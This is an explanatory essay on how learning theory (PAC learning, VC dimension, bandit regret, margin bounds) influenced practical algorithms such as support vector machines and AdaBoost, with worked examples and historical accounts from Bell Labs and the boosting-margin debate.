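# How learning theory has shaped practical machine learning algorithms, and what that suggests for AI alignment

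## What is learning theory, and how can it shape an algorithm?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a program can learn from data, under which assumptions, and with how much data and computation. Its theorems concern idealized learners, such as a program that sees random examples and must classify new ones, or one that must keep choosing among options with unknown payoffs. Practical machine learning has advanced mostly by trial and error on real data, but engineers have borrowed a good deal from the theory, including whole algorithms and single terms in formulas. Theorists have also explained methods that engineers already used.

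Nine methods show how learning theory and practical algorithms have influenced each other. Support vector machines and boosting sort items into classes. Adaptive optimizers adjust step sizes when training neural networks. Confidence-bound tree search picks moves in games. Thompson sampling and contextual bandits pick treatments, ads or news items while still learning which ones work. Exploration bonuses push a program toward situations it has rarely encountered. KL-regularized policy optimization trains language models on human feedback while keeping them close to an earlier version, and differential privacy limits what a computation can reveal about any one person.

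This history matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because some alignment researchers derive designs from theorems about idealized learners. How earlier theorems influenced working systems can help predict whether these designs will be used in working systems too.

### Learning from examples

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (1984) treated learning as gaining knowledge without explicit programming, and asked which concepts a program can learn in a reasonable number of steps. The resulting model, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, gave learning theory one of its basic definitions.

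*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) explains the model with papayas. A buyer wants to use a papaya's color and softness to predict whether it will taste good. She has already tasted some papayas, and a program uses her records to pick a classifier from a fixed set called the hypothesis class. The classifier's error is the probability that it misjudges a new papaya from the same source.

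The error parameter ε is the largest error the buyer will accept, and the failure probability δ is the largest probability she will accept of getting a classifier with a larger error. A class is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm that, for every choice of ε and δ above zero, needs only a fixed number of independent examples to have probability at least 1 − δ of returning a classifier with error at most ε. The same number must be enough for every distribution of papayas for which some classifier in the class is always right. The buyer cannot set δ to zero because she may, by bad luck, have tasted nearly identical fruit every time, and she cannot set ε to zero because no finite sample captures every detail of the distribution.

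The number of examples needed for a class of N classifiers is easy to derive. A classifier with error above ε agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such classifier agrees with all m examples is therefore at most N·e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives m = ln(N/δ)/ε. With ε and δ both at 5%, 337 examples are enough for a million classifiers, and 613 are enough for a trillion. If no classifier in the class is perfect, a weaker version of the definition compares the result with the best classifier in the class, and the number of examples then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

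The formula fails for infinite classes, and most interesting classes are infinite. For example, infinitely many straight lines could divide good papayas from bad ones on a chart of color against softness. Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found the right measure for infinite classes, called the VC dimension. It is the size of the largest set of points that the classifiers in a class can label in every possible way.

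A straight line can separate good points from bad ones under all eight possible labelings of three points at the corners of a triangle. Any four points in the plane have at least one labeling that no line can separate. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. If the four are corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore three, and in n dimensions the flat surfaces that replace lines have VC dimension n + 1. VC dimension does not always track the number of adjustable parameters. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) describes a family of sine-based classifiers with one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

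The central theorem of learning theory is that a hypothesis class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed to learn it grows roughly in proportion to that dimension.

### Learning from choices

Each papaya in a tasting record is labeled with how it tasted. By contrast, a website that chooses which headline to show a reader learns only whether the reader clicked on that headline. This is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the difficulty as balancing exploration, which gathers information, against exploitation, which uses it.

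Theorists score such a learner by its regret, which is the reward it loses by not always using the best fixed choice. Suppose readers click on one headline 5% of the time and on another 4%. A site that alternates between them for 10,000 visitors would get 450 clicks on average, while showing only the better headline would get 500, so its regret is 50 clicks. If the site keeps alternating, its regret grows in proportion to the number of visitors. A good algorithm shifts toward the better headline, so its regret per visitor falls toward zero.

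Often the learner knows something before it chooses, such as the reader's location, and the best headline can depend on it. The learner then needs a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its regret is measured against the best policy in some set. A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choices that, unlike those in a bandit problem, can affect later situations. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and its load. A step left changes where it can go next, and how it reached its current state doesn't matter. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that looks for good policies in such problems.

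Several of these methods need a measure of how far a new policy has moved from an old one. The usual choice is KL divergence, in full Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When there are two outcomes, and the first has probability p under one distribution and q under the other, the formula is

KL(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

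Suppose the old policy chose an action half the time and the new one chooses it 90% of the time. Then KL(0.9‖0.5) = 0.9·ln 1.8 + 0.1·ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If the new policy chose the action only 60% of the time, the divergence would be 0.02, and for identical policies it is zero. The order of the two policies matters, since KL(0.5‖0.9) is about 0.51. If the new policy sometimes takes an action that the old one never took, the divergence is infinite. Slivkins explains the divergence intuitively as the average evidence, per observation, that the data come from the first distribution and not the second.

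### How to read a bound

Most theorems in learning theory are bounds. How useful a bound is to an engineer depends on its assumptions, the range of cases it covers, its constants, and whether it is an upper or a lower bound.

The most common assumption is that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that future cases will come from the same one. The guarantee no longer applies if, for example, a buyer learns from one supplier's goods and then switches to another. Under this assumption, PAC bounds hold for every distribution. This generality is also their main problem, because the bounds must be large enough for the worst possible distribution. Theorists can narrow the range by assuming some structure in the problem. Slivkins notes that, for bandits, the result may still be too pessimistic if the bad cases are very rare, or too optimistic if the structure does not quite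 hold in practice.

Many theorems leave out constants that matter in practice. A typical result gives the number of examples needed as some constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension. This tells an engineer that halving the error takes four times the data, but not whether to start with a thousand examples or a million. Even explicit constants can be far off. Slivkins proves that no rule can tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time, with 99% reliability either way, in 625 flips or fewer. A standard calculation shows that about 54,000 flips are needed. Both figures grow with the inverse square of the coin's bias, so the theorem gives the right scaling, but its bound is more than 80 times too low.

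An upper bound on regret guarantees that a particular algorithm's regret will not exceed a certain amount on any problem the theorem covers. A lower bound shows that every algorithm has at least a certain amount of regret on some problem. With K arms and T rounds, good bandit algorithms have regret of at most a constant times √(KT·log T), and no algorithm can beat a constant times √(KT) on every problem. These bounds differ only by a factor of about √(log T), so little improvement is possible in the worst case, though much more may be possible on particular problems. For example, a program that always plays the first arm has no regret on problems where the first arm is best.

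### When a true bound is no use

A bound can be correct and still exclude nothing. Burges works with a classic result of Vapnik's, which holds with probability 1 − δ for n examples and VC dimension h:

error ≤ training error + √( (h·(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n ).

With 10,000 examples, a δ of 5% and lines in the plane (h = 3), the square root is about 0.058, so the true error is at most about six percentage points above the training error. This is a useful guarantee. A program that classifies documents by a weighted sum of the counts of 4,999 different words, a modest number for text, has a VC dimension of 5,000. With the same 10,000 examples, the square root is about 1.09. The theorem then guarantees only that the true error is at most 109 percentage points above the training error, which holds for every classifier, including one that is always wrong. Theorists call such a bound vacuous.

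This is normal for neural networks. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained a small network on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The network had 471,000 parameters, and the best known upper limit on its VC dimension was 26 million. It misclassified 1.8% of new images. They then trained a network of the same design on random labels. It also learned those almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on new images. A bound that depends only on the class of networks must hold for both runs, so it cannot be small.

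They did better with a bound that depends on the particular network found by training and on how far its weights had moved from a starting distribution, measured by KL divergence. For a version of the network with slightly randomized weights, this bound put the error at no more than 16.1%, against a measured 3.4%, which is loose but still informative.

The same approach has since reached language models. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied models that learn from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. To get an informative bound, they added steps to ordinary training. After training a model in the usual way, they taught its skills to a copy that differed from the base model by very few adjustable numbers, then rounded those numbers off. The copies kept 84–97% of the original's accuracy,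 and the bounds came within 6–11% of the accuracy the copies reached. The bounds cover these compressed copies, not the models that engineers would ordinarily have shipped.

A method without a useful bound may still work. The VC theorem states when a learner is sure to succeed on every distribution, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a complex class may still do well on the particular distributions it is used on. Burges's example is the nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored training point. It has infinite VC dimension but often works well.

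### Three roles, three questions

Learning theory has influenced algorithms even though many of its bounds are vacuous in practice, because a theorem can be useful in three ways and only one of them requires the bound to hold in use.

Theory serves as inspiration when a theorem or its proof suggests the form of an algorithm. A bound shows which quantities error depends on, and a designer can build a method that keeps those quantities small. Burges describes picking the family of classifiers with the lowest bound and, when all the bounds are too loose to certify anything, hoping that they still rank the families correctly. Experiments have to test whether they do. In the blog post *Use of Learning Theory*, the machine learning researcher John Langford finds theory most useful in its crudest forms, and adds that an algorithm designed with theory in mind can be more automatic, needing less expert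 tuning.

Theory serves as justification when a theorem explains or defends an algorithm that already existed. Such a theorem can help engineers predict when the algorithm will fail, but it may not identify why the algorithm works. The textbook explanation of good generalization was that successful learners choose from a simple class of models or give up some accuracy on the training data for a simpler model. Large neural networks do neither, yet many of them generalize well.

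When a deployed system meets a theorem's assumptions, the theorem's conclusion holds in use, and the theory serves as a guarantee. This standard is hard to meet because it depends on the system as well as the mathematics. The bounds of Zhu and colleagues, for instance, do not cover a model whose tools change between training and deployment.

*High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (2024) quotes a similar list from the statistician Leo Breiman, in which theory offers comfort, insight, innovation and suggestion. Comfort and insight are kinds of justification, and innovation and suggestion are close to inspiration. The list does not include guarantees in the strict sense.

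To tell which role a theorem played in a given case, one has to ask whether it came before the algorithm. A theorem proved after an algorithm was invented cannot have inspired it, though it may improve later ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) compares neural networks to steam engines, which preceded thermodynamics. Even a theorem that came first may not have influenced the algorithm, so it also helps to know what the inventors had read and what they said they were trying to do.

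The next question is whether the theorem's assumptions hold for the deployed version. Answering it means checking separately whether the data are independent, whether the rewards stay within fixed limits, and whether the learner computes the same thing it computes in the proof.

When turning the algorithm in a proof into a working program, engineers may have replaced a constant with a number that worked better in tests, dropped a step that took too much computing time, or used a neural network where the theorem has a table of exact counts. A larger constant may only loosen a bound, but replacing the table with a neural network usually means the proof no longer applies to the program that runs.

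## Did statistical learning theory produce the support vector machine?

The support vector machine (SVM) is the standard example of an algorithm that came out of learning theory. It sorts items into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Vladimir Vapnik helped create both the theory and the method. By his account, the theory was developed in the 1970s and led to algorithms such as the SVM in the 1990s.

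The widest-gap boundary came before the theory of capacity that later explained it. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, trace the boundary to 1965. The first paper in which Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis described the foundations of their theory appeared in 1968, according to Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*. The other two parts of the support vector machine, kernels and soft margins, have separate origins.

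### The widest gap

Suppose a buyer plots papayas with color on the horizontal axis and softness on the vertical axis. The good ones are at (3, 0) and (4, 2), and the bad ones are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Many straight lines separate the two groups. The vertical line at color 2 is farthest from the nearest fruit on either side, at a distance of 1.

In any number of dimensions, a flat boundary (a hyperplane) consists of the points x where w·x + b = 0. Here w is a list of weights, w·x is the weighted sum of the coordinates of x, and b shifts the boundary. If good fruit have the label y = +1 and bad fruit y = −1, the margin of an example is

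margin = y(w·x + b)/‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. This is the distance from the example to the boundary, with a minus sign if the example lies on the wrong side. The margin of a boundary on a set of examples is the smallest margin among them.

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it was, so one can choose the scale at which the nearest example has y(w·x + b) = 1. Its margin is then 1/‖w‖, and the widest gap belongs to the shortest w that meets the constraints:

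minimize ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i.

For the four papayas, the answer is w = (1, 0) and b = −2. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik stressed in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (1992) that this kind of problem has no local optima to get stuck in, whereas other training methods could give results that depended on the starting point.

Only the examples nearest the line determine its position. Removing the papayas at (4, 2) and (0, 1) would not move the line, because it depends only on (3, 0) and (1, 0). The examples that determine the line are called support vectors. Leave-one-out testing removes one example from the training set, retrains on the rest, tests on the removed example, and repeats this for every example. If the removed example was not a support vector, the boundary does not move and classifies it correctly. The share of mistakes is therefore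 at most the number of support vectors divided by the number of examples. Averaged over possible training sets, the error on new data is bounded by the same ratio, which does not include the number of weights.

### Kernels

A flat boundary is often too simple. The usual remedy is to add products of the inputs as extra features, such as color squared or color times softness, and look for a flat boundary in the larger space. The number of features then grows very quickly. For images of 256 pixels, Cortes and Vapnik count about a billion dimensions when the features include products of up to four pixel values.

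The way around this starts from the form of the solution, which is always w = α₁y₁x₁ + … + αₙyₙxₙ, where every αᵢ is at least zero and only support vectors have an αᵢ above zero. In the papaya example the two support vectors each have α = ½, and ½(3, 0) − ½(1, 0) gives (1, 0) as it should. Putting this form back into the problem yields an equivalent one, the dual:

maximize Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

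The examples now enter only through the products xᵢ·xⱼ. Classifying a new point x also uses only products, because the machine needs just the sign of Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b. A kernel is a function K(u, v) that equals the product of u and v in some larger feature space, and the kernel trick replaces each plain product with K.

For vectors u and v with two components each, the kernel K(u, v) = (u·v)² equals the dot product of (u₁², √2·u₁u₂, u₂²) and (v₁², √2·v₁v₂, v₂²), so it works in a space of three features without computing them. With u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), u·v is 5 and the kernel is 25. Computing the features and taking their dot product gives 9 + 12 + 4, also 25. Raising the power to seven takes almost no extra computation, although the number of features grows enormously when the vectors have many components. Mercer's theorem gives the condition a function must meet to be a dot product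 in some feature space.

In *Data Mining History*, Isabelle Guyon (2016) describes how the support vector machine was developed at Bell Labs in 1991. She had compared kernel methods with neural networks in Paris and had taken an interest in a widest-margin algorithm by two physicists, Marc Mézard and Werner Krauth. She shared an office with Vapnik, who was promoting his own algorithm from the 1960s. Her husband, Bernhard Boser, decided to program Vapnik's algorithm in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. When the linear version worked, Vapnik suggested adding products of features. Guyon proposed the kernel trick instead, from a 1960s method by Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer. Vapnik resisted at first because those three had belonged to a competing team at his institute in Russia, but Boser tried it anyway.

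### Soft margins

The 1992 method looked for a boundary that made no mistakes on the training data, if necessary after someone had removed odd examples. Real data often allow no such boundary. Cortes and Vapnik would have liked to find the one with the fewest mistakes, but that problem is NP-complete, which means in practice that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. They settled for a substitute that a computer can solve. Each example gets a slack ξᵢ, the amount by which it falls short of its constraint, and the total slack adds to the cost:

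minimize ½‖w‖² + C·Σᵢ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

A papaya with a slack of 0.4 is on the right side of the line but too close to it, while one with a slack of 1.5 is on the wrong side. A large C penalizes shortfalls heavily, and a small C allows a wider margin with more of them. In the dual, the only change is that no αᵢ may exceed C, which limits the influence of any single example. This became the standard version, though Cortes and Vapnik squared the total slack in their own experiments. No theorem gives the value of C, so engineers usually try several and keep the one that does best on held-out data.

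### How a margin limits capacity

Vapnik's theory connects all this to error on new data through structural risk minimization. The designer arranges classifiers in nested sets of growing capacity, finds the lowest training error in each set, adds a penalty that grows with capacity, and picks the set with the smallest total. The penalty comes from a bound like Vapnik's in the previous section.

Cortes and Vapnik present the widest-margin boundary as a case of this principle. It holds training error at zero and makes the penalty small by keeping w short. The VC dimension of flat boundaries in general is one more than the number of dimensions, or about a billion here, which is too large to help. A short proof shows that requiring a margin changes this number.

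Suppose m points x₁, …, xₘ lie within distance R of the origin, and for every way of labeling them ±1 some boundary through the origin gets all of them right with margin at least γ. For labels y₁, …, yₘ, let w be the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to its positive side. Each margin yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is at least γ, so adding them up gives mγ ≤ w·(y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ). Since w has length 1, the right side is at most the length of the vector y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ. If the labels are chosen by coin flips, the cross terms in this vector's squared length average to zero, so its expected squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of the points, which is at most mR². Some labeling must therefore give a vector no longer than R√m. For that labeling mγ ≤ R√m, so m ≤ R²/γ².

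Allowing a boundary that does not pass through the origin adds at most one to the capacity, so the capacity is at most R²/γ² + 1. With radius 1 and margin 0.1, this bound is 101, whether the space has a thousand dimensions or a billion. For the document classifier in the previous section, replacing 5,000 with 101 in Vapnik's formula reduces the allowance above training error from 109 percentage points to about 25.

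### A margin measured after training

That last step is not valid. The VC theorem applies to a set of classifiers that the designer fixes before seeing the data, but which boundaries have a margin of at least 0.1 depends on where the examples fall. A boundary can be at least 0.1 away from every training papaya and pass within 0.001 of the next one. Someone who trains first, measures the margin and then looks up the matching capacity has used the data to choose the set.

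John Shawe-Taylor, Peter Bartlett, Robert Williamson and Martin Anthony repaired the argument in 1998. They measured capacity at a chosen scale γ by the fat-shattering dimension, the largest number of points that a set of functions can label in every way with a margin of at least γ. This dimension depends only on the functions and the region where the data lie, so it does not change with the training sample. For weights of length 1, the coin-flipping proof shows that it is at most R²/γ².

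Two functions whose outputs differ by less than γ/2 on the relevant points are interchangeable for this purpose, because a margin of γ absorbs the difference. When the fat-shattering dimension is small, a limited number of functions can therefore represent the infinitely many boundaries, and an argument like the one for finite classes works. Nobody knows γ in advance, so the proof covers a series of scales, such as ½, ¼ and ⅛, and divides the failure probability δ among them. After training, one rounds the observed margin down to the nearest scale in the series. Covering many scales adds some logarithmic factors to the bound, and the guarantee is strong only when the sample has a large margin.

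The bounds remained loose. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002) lists the constants in the bounds of Shawe-Taylor and colleagues and of Bartlett as 1,000 or unstated, compared with 9 or 18 for its own. In a bound of the form constant × (R²/γ²)/n, with radius R = 1 and margin γ = 0.1, a constant of 1,000 guarantees nothing for the first 100,000 examples, even ignoring the logarithms. With a constant of 9, the bound begins to guarantee something after 900 examples, and it guarantees an error under 5% after 18,000.

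The theorem that properly covers an observed margin came six years after the algorithm. In 1992 the theory probably gave researchers a reason to expect that using a billion features with a few thousand examples would not necessarily lead to overfitting. Boser and colleagues open their paper with the need to match capacity to the amount of data, and they present margin maximization as an automatic way to do this. They also note that the largest margin does not guarantee the best performance on new data. They chose not to use a solver with a proven running time because solvers without one were faster in practice.

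### Handwritten digits

The method became known through tests on images of digits. In 1992 Boser and colleagues used a clean set written by ten people and another from real mail. Errors dropped sharply as they moved from linear boundaries to third-order polynomials, and higher orders changed little. In the mail set, some of the support vectors with the largest weights were meaningless images, and removing these improved the linear classifier.

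Cortes and Vapnik reported fuller results in 1995. On 7,300 training and 2,000 test images from the US Postal Service, they trained one classifier per digit and varied the degree of the polynomial kernel:

| Degree | Features | Support vectors per classifier | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 200 | 12.0% |
| 2 | about 33,000 | 127 | 4.7% |
| 4 | about 1 billion | 165 | 4.3% |
| 7 | about 10¹⁶ | 190 | 4.3% |

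The seventh-degree machine did not overfit severely, although a count of its parameters would predict that it would. LeNet1, a five-layer neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had designed for such images, had an error of 5.1%, decision trees 16–17%, and people 2.5%. On a larger set of 60,000 training images, the fourth-degree machine reached an error of 1.1%. It had no information about which pixels were neighbors, and would have done as well if the pixels had been scrambled the same way in every image.

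The support-vector ratio gave much tighter estimates here than the capacity bounds did. On the postal images it never exceeded 3% for a single digit's classifier, and the measured error never exceeded 1.5%. On the larger set the classifier for the digit 9 had 2,765 support vectors, a ratio of 4.6%, and misclassified 0.63% of the test images. At worst, for that digit, the ratio was about seven times the measured error, which is good by the standards of the field. But the theorem concerns the average over many training sets, and Cortes and Vapnik had only one, so the ratio could estimate the error of their machine but not guarantee it.

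### How neural networks displaced the method

In 1998 Burges listed uses of SVMs in face detection, speaker identification, text categorization and particle physics. By then, most machine learning researchers had given up on neural networks. In the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* (2012), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says that SVMs needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory.

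Hinton also showed the record of two bets from 1995 between Vapnik and Larry Jackel, who headed their department at Bell Labs. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theoretical understanding, with conditions and bounds, of why big neural networks trained by backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute how each weight in a network should change. Vapnik bet that they would not, but added that he would win anyway if he worked it out himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Hinton thinks both men were wrong, because slow computers and small data sets held the networks back, and theory had little to do with it.

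LeCun, who worked in the same department, puts more blame on theory. In an interview with Tom Mitchell for the podcast *Machine Learning*, he says that although neural networks performed well, researchers dropped them because the theory was unsatisfactory, and he calls this completely wrong as a method. LeCun and Hinton both had a stake in the rival approach, but later results supported them. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition competition, and LeCun recalls that within two years the main computer vision conference accepted almost no papers that did not use one.

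The SVM had two weaknesses that its theory did not address. First, a kernel fixes the features in advance and training only weights them, so the machine cannot build features in layers, from edges to shapes to objects. LeCun's *End-to-End Learning* (2008) called kernel methods "glorified template matching" for this reason. Second, the computation grows quickly with the size of the training set. The dual problem has one kernel value for every pair of examples, so a million examples give a trillion values. LeCun's *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* (2007) argued that insisting on problems with a single optimum often leads to this sort of growth. Vapnik was not persuaded. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reported that he still spoke of deep learning as having the flavor of brute force.

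According to CBMM's *Fit Without Fear*, the abstract of a talk at an MIT research center, both kernel machines and their rivals can perform well on new data after fitting the training data almost exactly, which is at odds with most theory. Limited capacity may therefore be only part of the reason kernel machines work.

SVMs remain a reasonable choice when examples are few and noisy and someone has already designed good features, which are roughly the cases Hinton conceded to them in 2012. The blog A History of AI lists fraud detection, spam filtering and medical diagnosis as current uses. The margin and the number of support vectors are known only after training, so the blog overstates the case when it says SVMs let engineers calculate bounds on performance before building anything.

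## How did a question about weak learners lead to gradient-boosted trees?

Boosting combines many crude classifiers into one accurate classifier. It began as a question in the PAC model, and theorists answered it before anyone had a practical program. In 1988 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a learner that does slightly better than guessing can be turned into one that is as accurate as the user likes.

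A weak learner, unlike a PAC learner, only has to do better than chance. For every distribution of examples it must, with high probability, return a classifier with error at most ½ − γ, where the edge γ is some positive number. In *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (2002), Robert Schapire gives the example of a spam filter that looks only for the phrase "buy now". This rule misses most spam, but it is easy to find and better than chance.

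Kearns argued convincingly that the obvious approach, running the weak learner many times and taking a vote, does not work. If the learner is trained on the same distribution every time, it may return the same classifier every time, and a vote among identical classifiers gives the same predictions as any one of them.

### Three classifiers and a vote

In *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990), Schapire solved the problem by changing the examples that the learner sees. Suppose its classifiers always have error b, somewhere below ½. The method calls the learner three times:

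1. It trains h₁ on the original distribution.
2. It trains h₂ on a reweighted distribution in which h₁ is right exactly half the time. There h₁ is no better than a coin flip, so h₂ must contain new information.
3. It trains h₃ only on examples where h₁ and h₂ disagree.

The majority vote of the three has error 3b² − 2b³, the same as three independent voters would have. Let q be the probability that h₁ and h₂ are both wrong, and p the probability that only h₂ is wrong. Since h₂ has error b under the reweighting in step 2, p/(2(1 − b)) + q/(2b) = b. The vote fails if h₁ and h₂ are both wrong, or if they disagree and h₃ is wrong, so its error is q + b(p + b − q). Substituting for p cancels q and leaves 3b² − 2b³.

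One round of the construction reduces an error of 0.40 to 0.352. Using the whole procedure as the learner in another round reduces it to about 0.284, and six levels in total reduce it to about 0.002. Weak and strong learnability are therefore equivalent.

The method was awkward to run because six levels take 3⁶ = 729 calls to the weak learner, and the deeper calls use only examples that have passed several filters, which wastes most of the data. Freund (1990), in *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, replaced the nested votes with a single large vote and proved that it used the smallest possible number of classifiers. But his method required the edge to be specified in advance, and engineers do not know it. Harris Drucker, Schapire and Patrice Simard encountered these practical limits when they ran the first boosting experiments, on character recognition.

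### AdaBoost from an allocation problem

The practical version came from a different branch of theory, online learning. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, studied how to divide a budget among N options each day when the losses are revealed only afterwards. Their algorithm, Hedge, adapts a rule by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. It starts with equal weights and, after each day, multiplies each option's weight by β^loss, where β is between 0 and 1. With a suitable β, its regret after T days (its total loss minus that of the best single option) is at most about √(T·ln N), whatever the losses are.

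Hedge becomes a boosting algorithm when the options are the training examples and the days are calls to the weak learner. An example's loss is 1 when the current classifier gets it right and 0 otherwise, so weight moves toward the examples that the classifiers get wrong. Every classifier is right on at least ½ + γ of the weight, so Hedge's total loss after T rounds is at least (½ + γ)T. By the regret bound, no example's total loss can be much smaller. Once T is large compared with ln(m)/γ², where m is the number of examples, every example's total loss is above T/2. More than half the classifiers are then right on each example, so their majority vote classifies the whole training set correctly.

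AdaBoost refines this by letting the multiplier depend on each classifier's error, so nobody has to know the edge beforehand. In round t, it does the following:

- It trains a classifier hₜ on the weighted examples and adds up the weight of its mistakes, εₜ.
- It gives hₜ the voting weight αₜ = ½·ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ).
- It multiplies the weights of the correctly classified examples by e^(−αₜ) and those of the misclassified ones by e^(αₜ), then rescales all weights to sum to one.

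The final classifier is the sign of f(x) = Σₜ αₜhₜ(x). Suppose the first rule misjudges three of ten equally weighted papayas. Then ε is 0.3 and α is about 0.42. After the update, each misjudged papaya has weight 1/6 and each of the others has weight 1/14, so the three mistakes together make up half the total weight. Schapire used the same reweighting for h₂.

The training error has a simple bound. A misclassified example has y·f(x) ≤ 0, so e^(−y·f(x)) is at least 1, and the average of this quantity over the examples is at least the training error. The average also equals the product of the rescaling factors, which are 2√(εₜ(1 − εₜ)). Writing γₜ = ½ − εₜ gives

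training error ≤ exp(−2·Σₜ γₜ²).

If the edge is 0.1 in every round, the bound is e^(−0.02T). With 1,000 training examples, any training error below 1/1,000 must be zero, and the bound falls below that level at round 346.

The steady edge is a strong assumption. It fails if the data contains two identical papayas with opposite labels, because every rule has error ½ on a distribution that puts half the weight on each. On real data, the weighted error tends to rise from round to round, sometimes toward ½.

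### Overfitting that often failed to appear

Freund and Schapire first bounded the error on new data by the training error plus a term of order √(Td/m), where T is the number of rounds, d is the VC dimension of the weak classifiers, and m is the number of training examples. This term grows with T, so the bound suggested that boosting for too long would overfit. Sometimes it did, but several researchers found cases where test error kept falling for hundreds of rounds.

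Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, found a stark conflict between the old bound and test results on a dataset of printed letters. A single C4.5 decision tree misclassified 13.8% of the test examples. Bagging, which trains trees on random resamples and takes a plain vote, had a test error of 6.6% with 1,000 trees, while AdaBoost had 3.1% with the same number. AdaBoost's training error was already zero after five trees, when its test error was 8.4%. Between 5 and 1,000 trees, the complexity term in the old bound grew 14-fold and the combined classifier grew to more than two million nodes, yet the test error fell by more than half.

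Their explanation was that the votes were becoming more decisive. The margin of an example, in a vote, is the share of voting weight for the correct label minus the largest share for any wrong one. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did. They proved that, for any threshold θ, the error on new data is at most

(share of training examples with margin ≤ θ) + a term of order √(d/(mθ²)),

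with some logarithmic factors. The number of rounds does not appear. The proof draws a modest number of the trees at random, in proportion to their voting weights. If most margins are large, this small committee nearly always agrees with the full vote, so the huge classifier behaves like a simple one. A second theorem showed that AdaBoost produces large margins when the edge holds up.

Here the theory served as justification. The bounds guarantee nothing until there are tens of thousands of examples, and Schapire and colleagues called them too loose for practical quantitative predictions.

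Leo Breiman tested the margin explanation with arc-gv, a variant of AdaBoost he published in 1999 that provably drives the smallest margin toward its largest possible value. With trees that had a fixed number of leaves, arc-gv gave consistently higher margins than AdaBoost but did worse on test data in almost every case. Breiman concluded that the explanation was in serious doubt.

Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 500 rounds and 16-leaf trees, and got the same result:

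| Data | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 3.04% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46% | 7.69% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96% | 1.76% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
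| DNA splice sites | 3.18% | 3.45% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

They argued that Breiman had not held complexity fixed. The arc-gv trees had the same number of leaves but were deeper, and individually they showed a larger gap between training and test error. Since the bound depends on the complexity of the trees as well as the margins, deeper trees could cancel the benefit of larger margins. They then used decision stumps, trees with a single split, which are all equally complex. With stumps, arc-gv usually had the larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had much larger average margins (0.27 against 0.07 on the breast cancer data) and a lower test error on four of the five data sets.

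The reply shows that Breiman's results are compatible with the theorem. It does not show that margins cause the good performance, because the theorem did not predict which algorithm would perform better. Reyzin and Schapire accepted Breiman's point that maximizing margins is not enough, and they left open whether arc-gv could achieve better margins overall with any equally complex weak classifiers.

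### Boosting as step-by-step loss minimization

Meanwhile, statisticians had found a way to describe AdaBoost without weak learners or margins. Each round adds one term αₜhₜ to f, chosen to reduce the exponential loss Σᵢ e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ)) as much as possible, and leaves the earlier terms unchanged. The proof of the training-error bound already contains this description.

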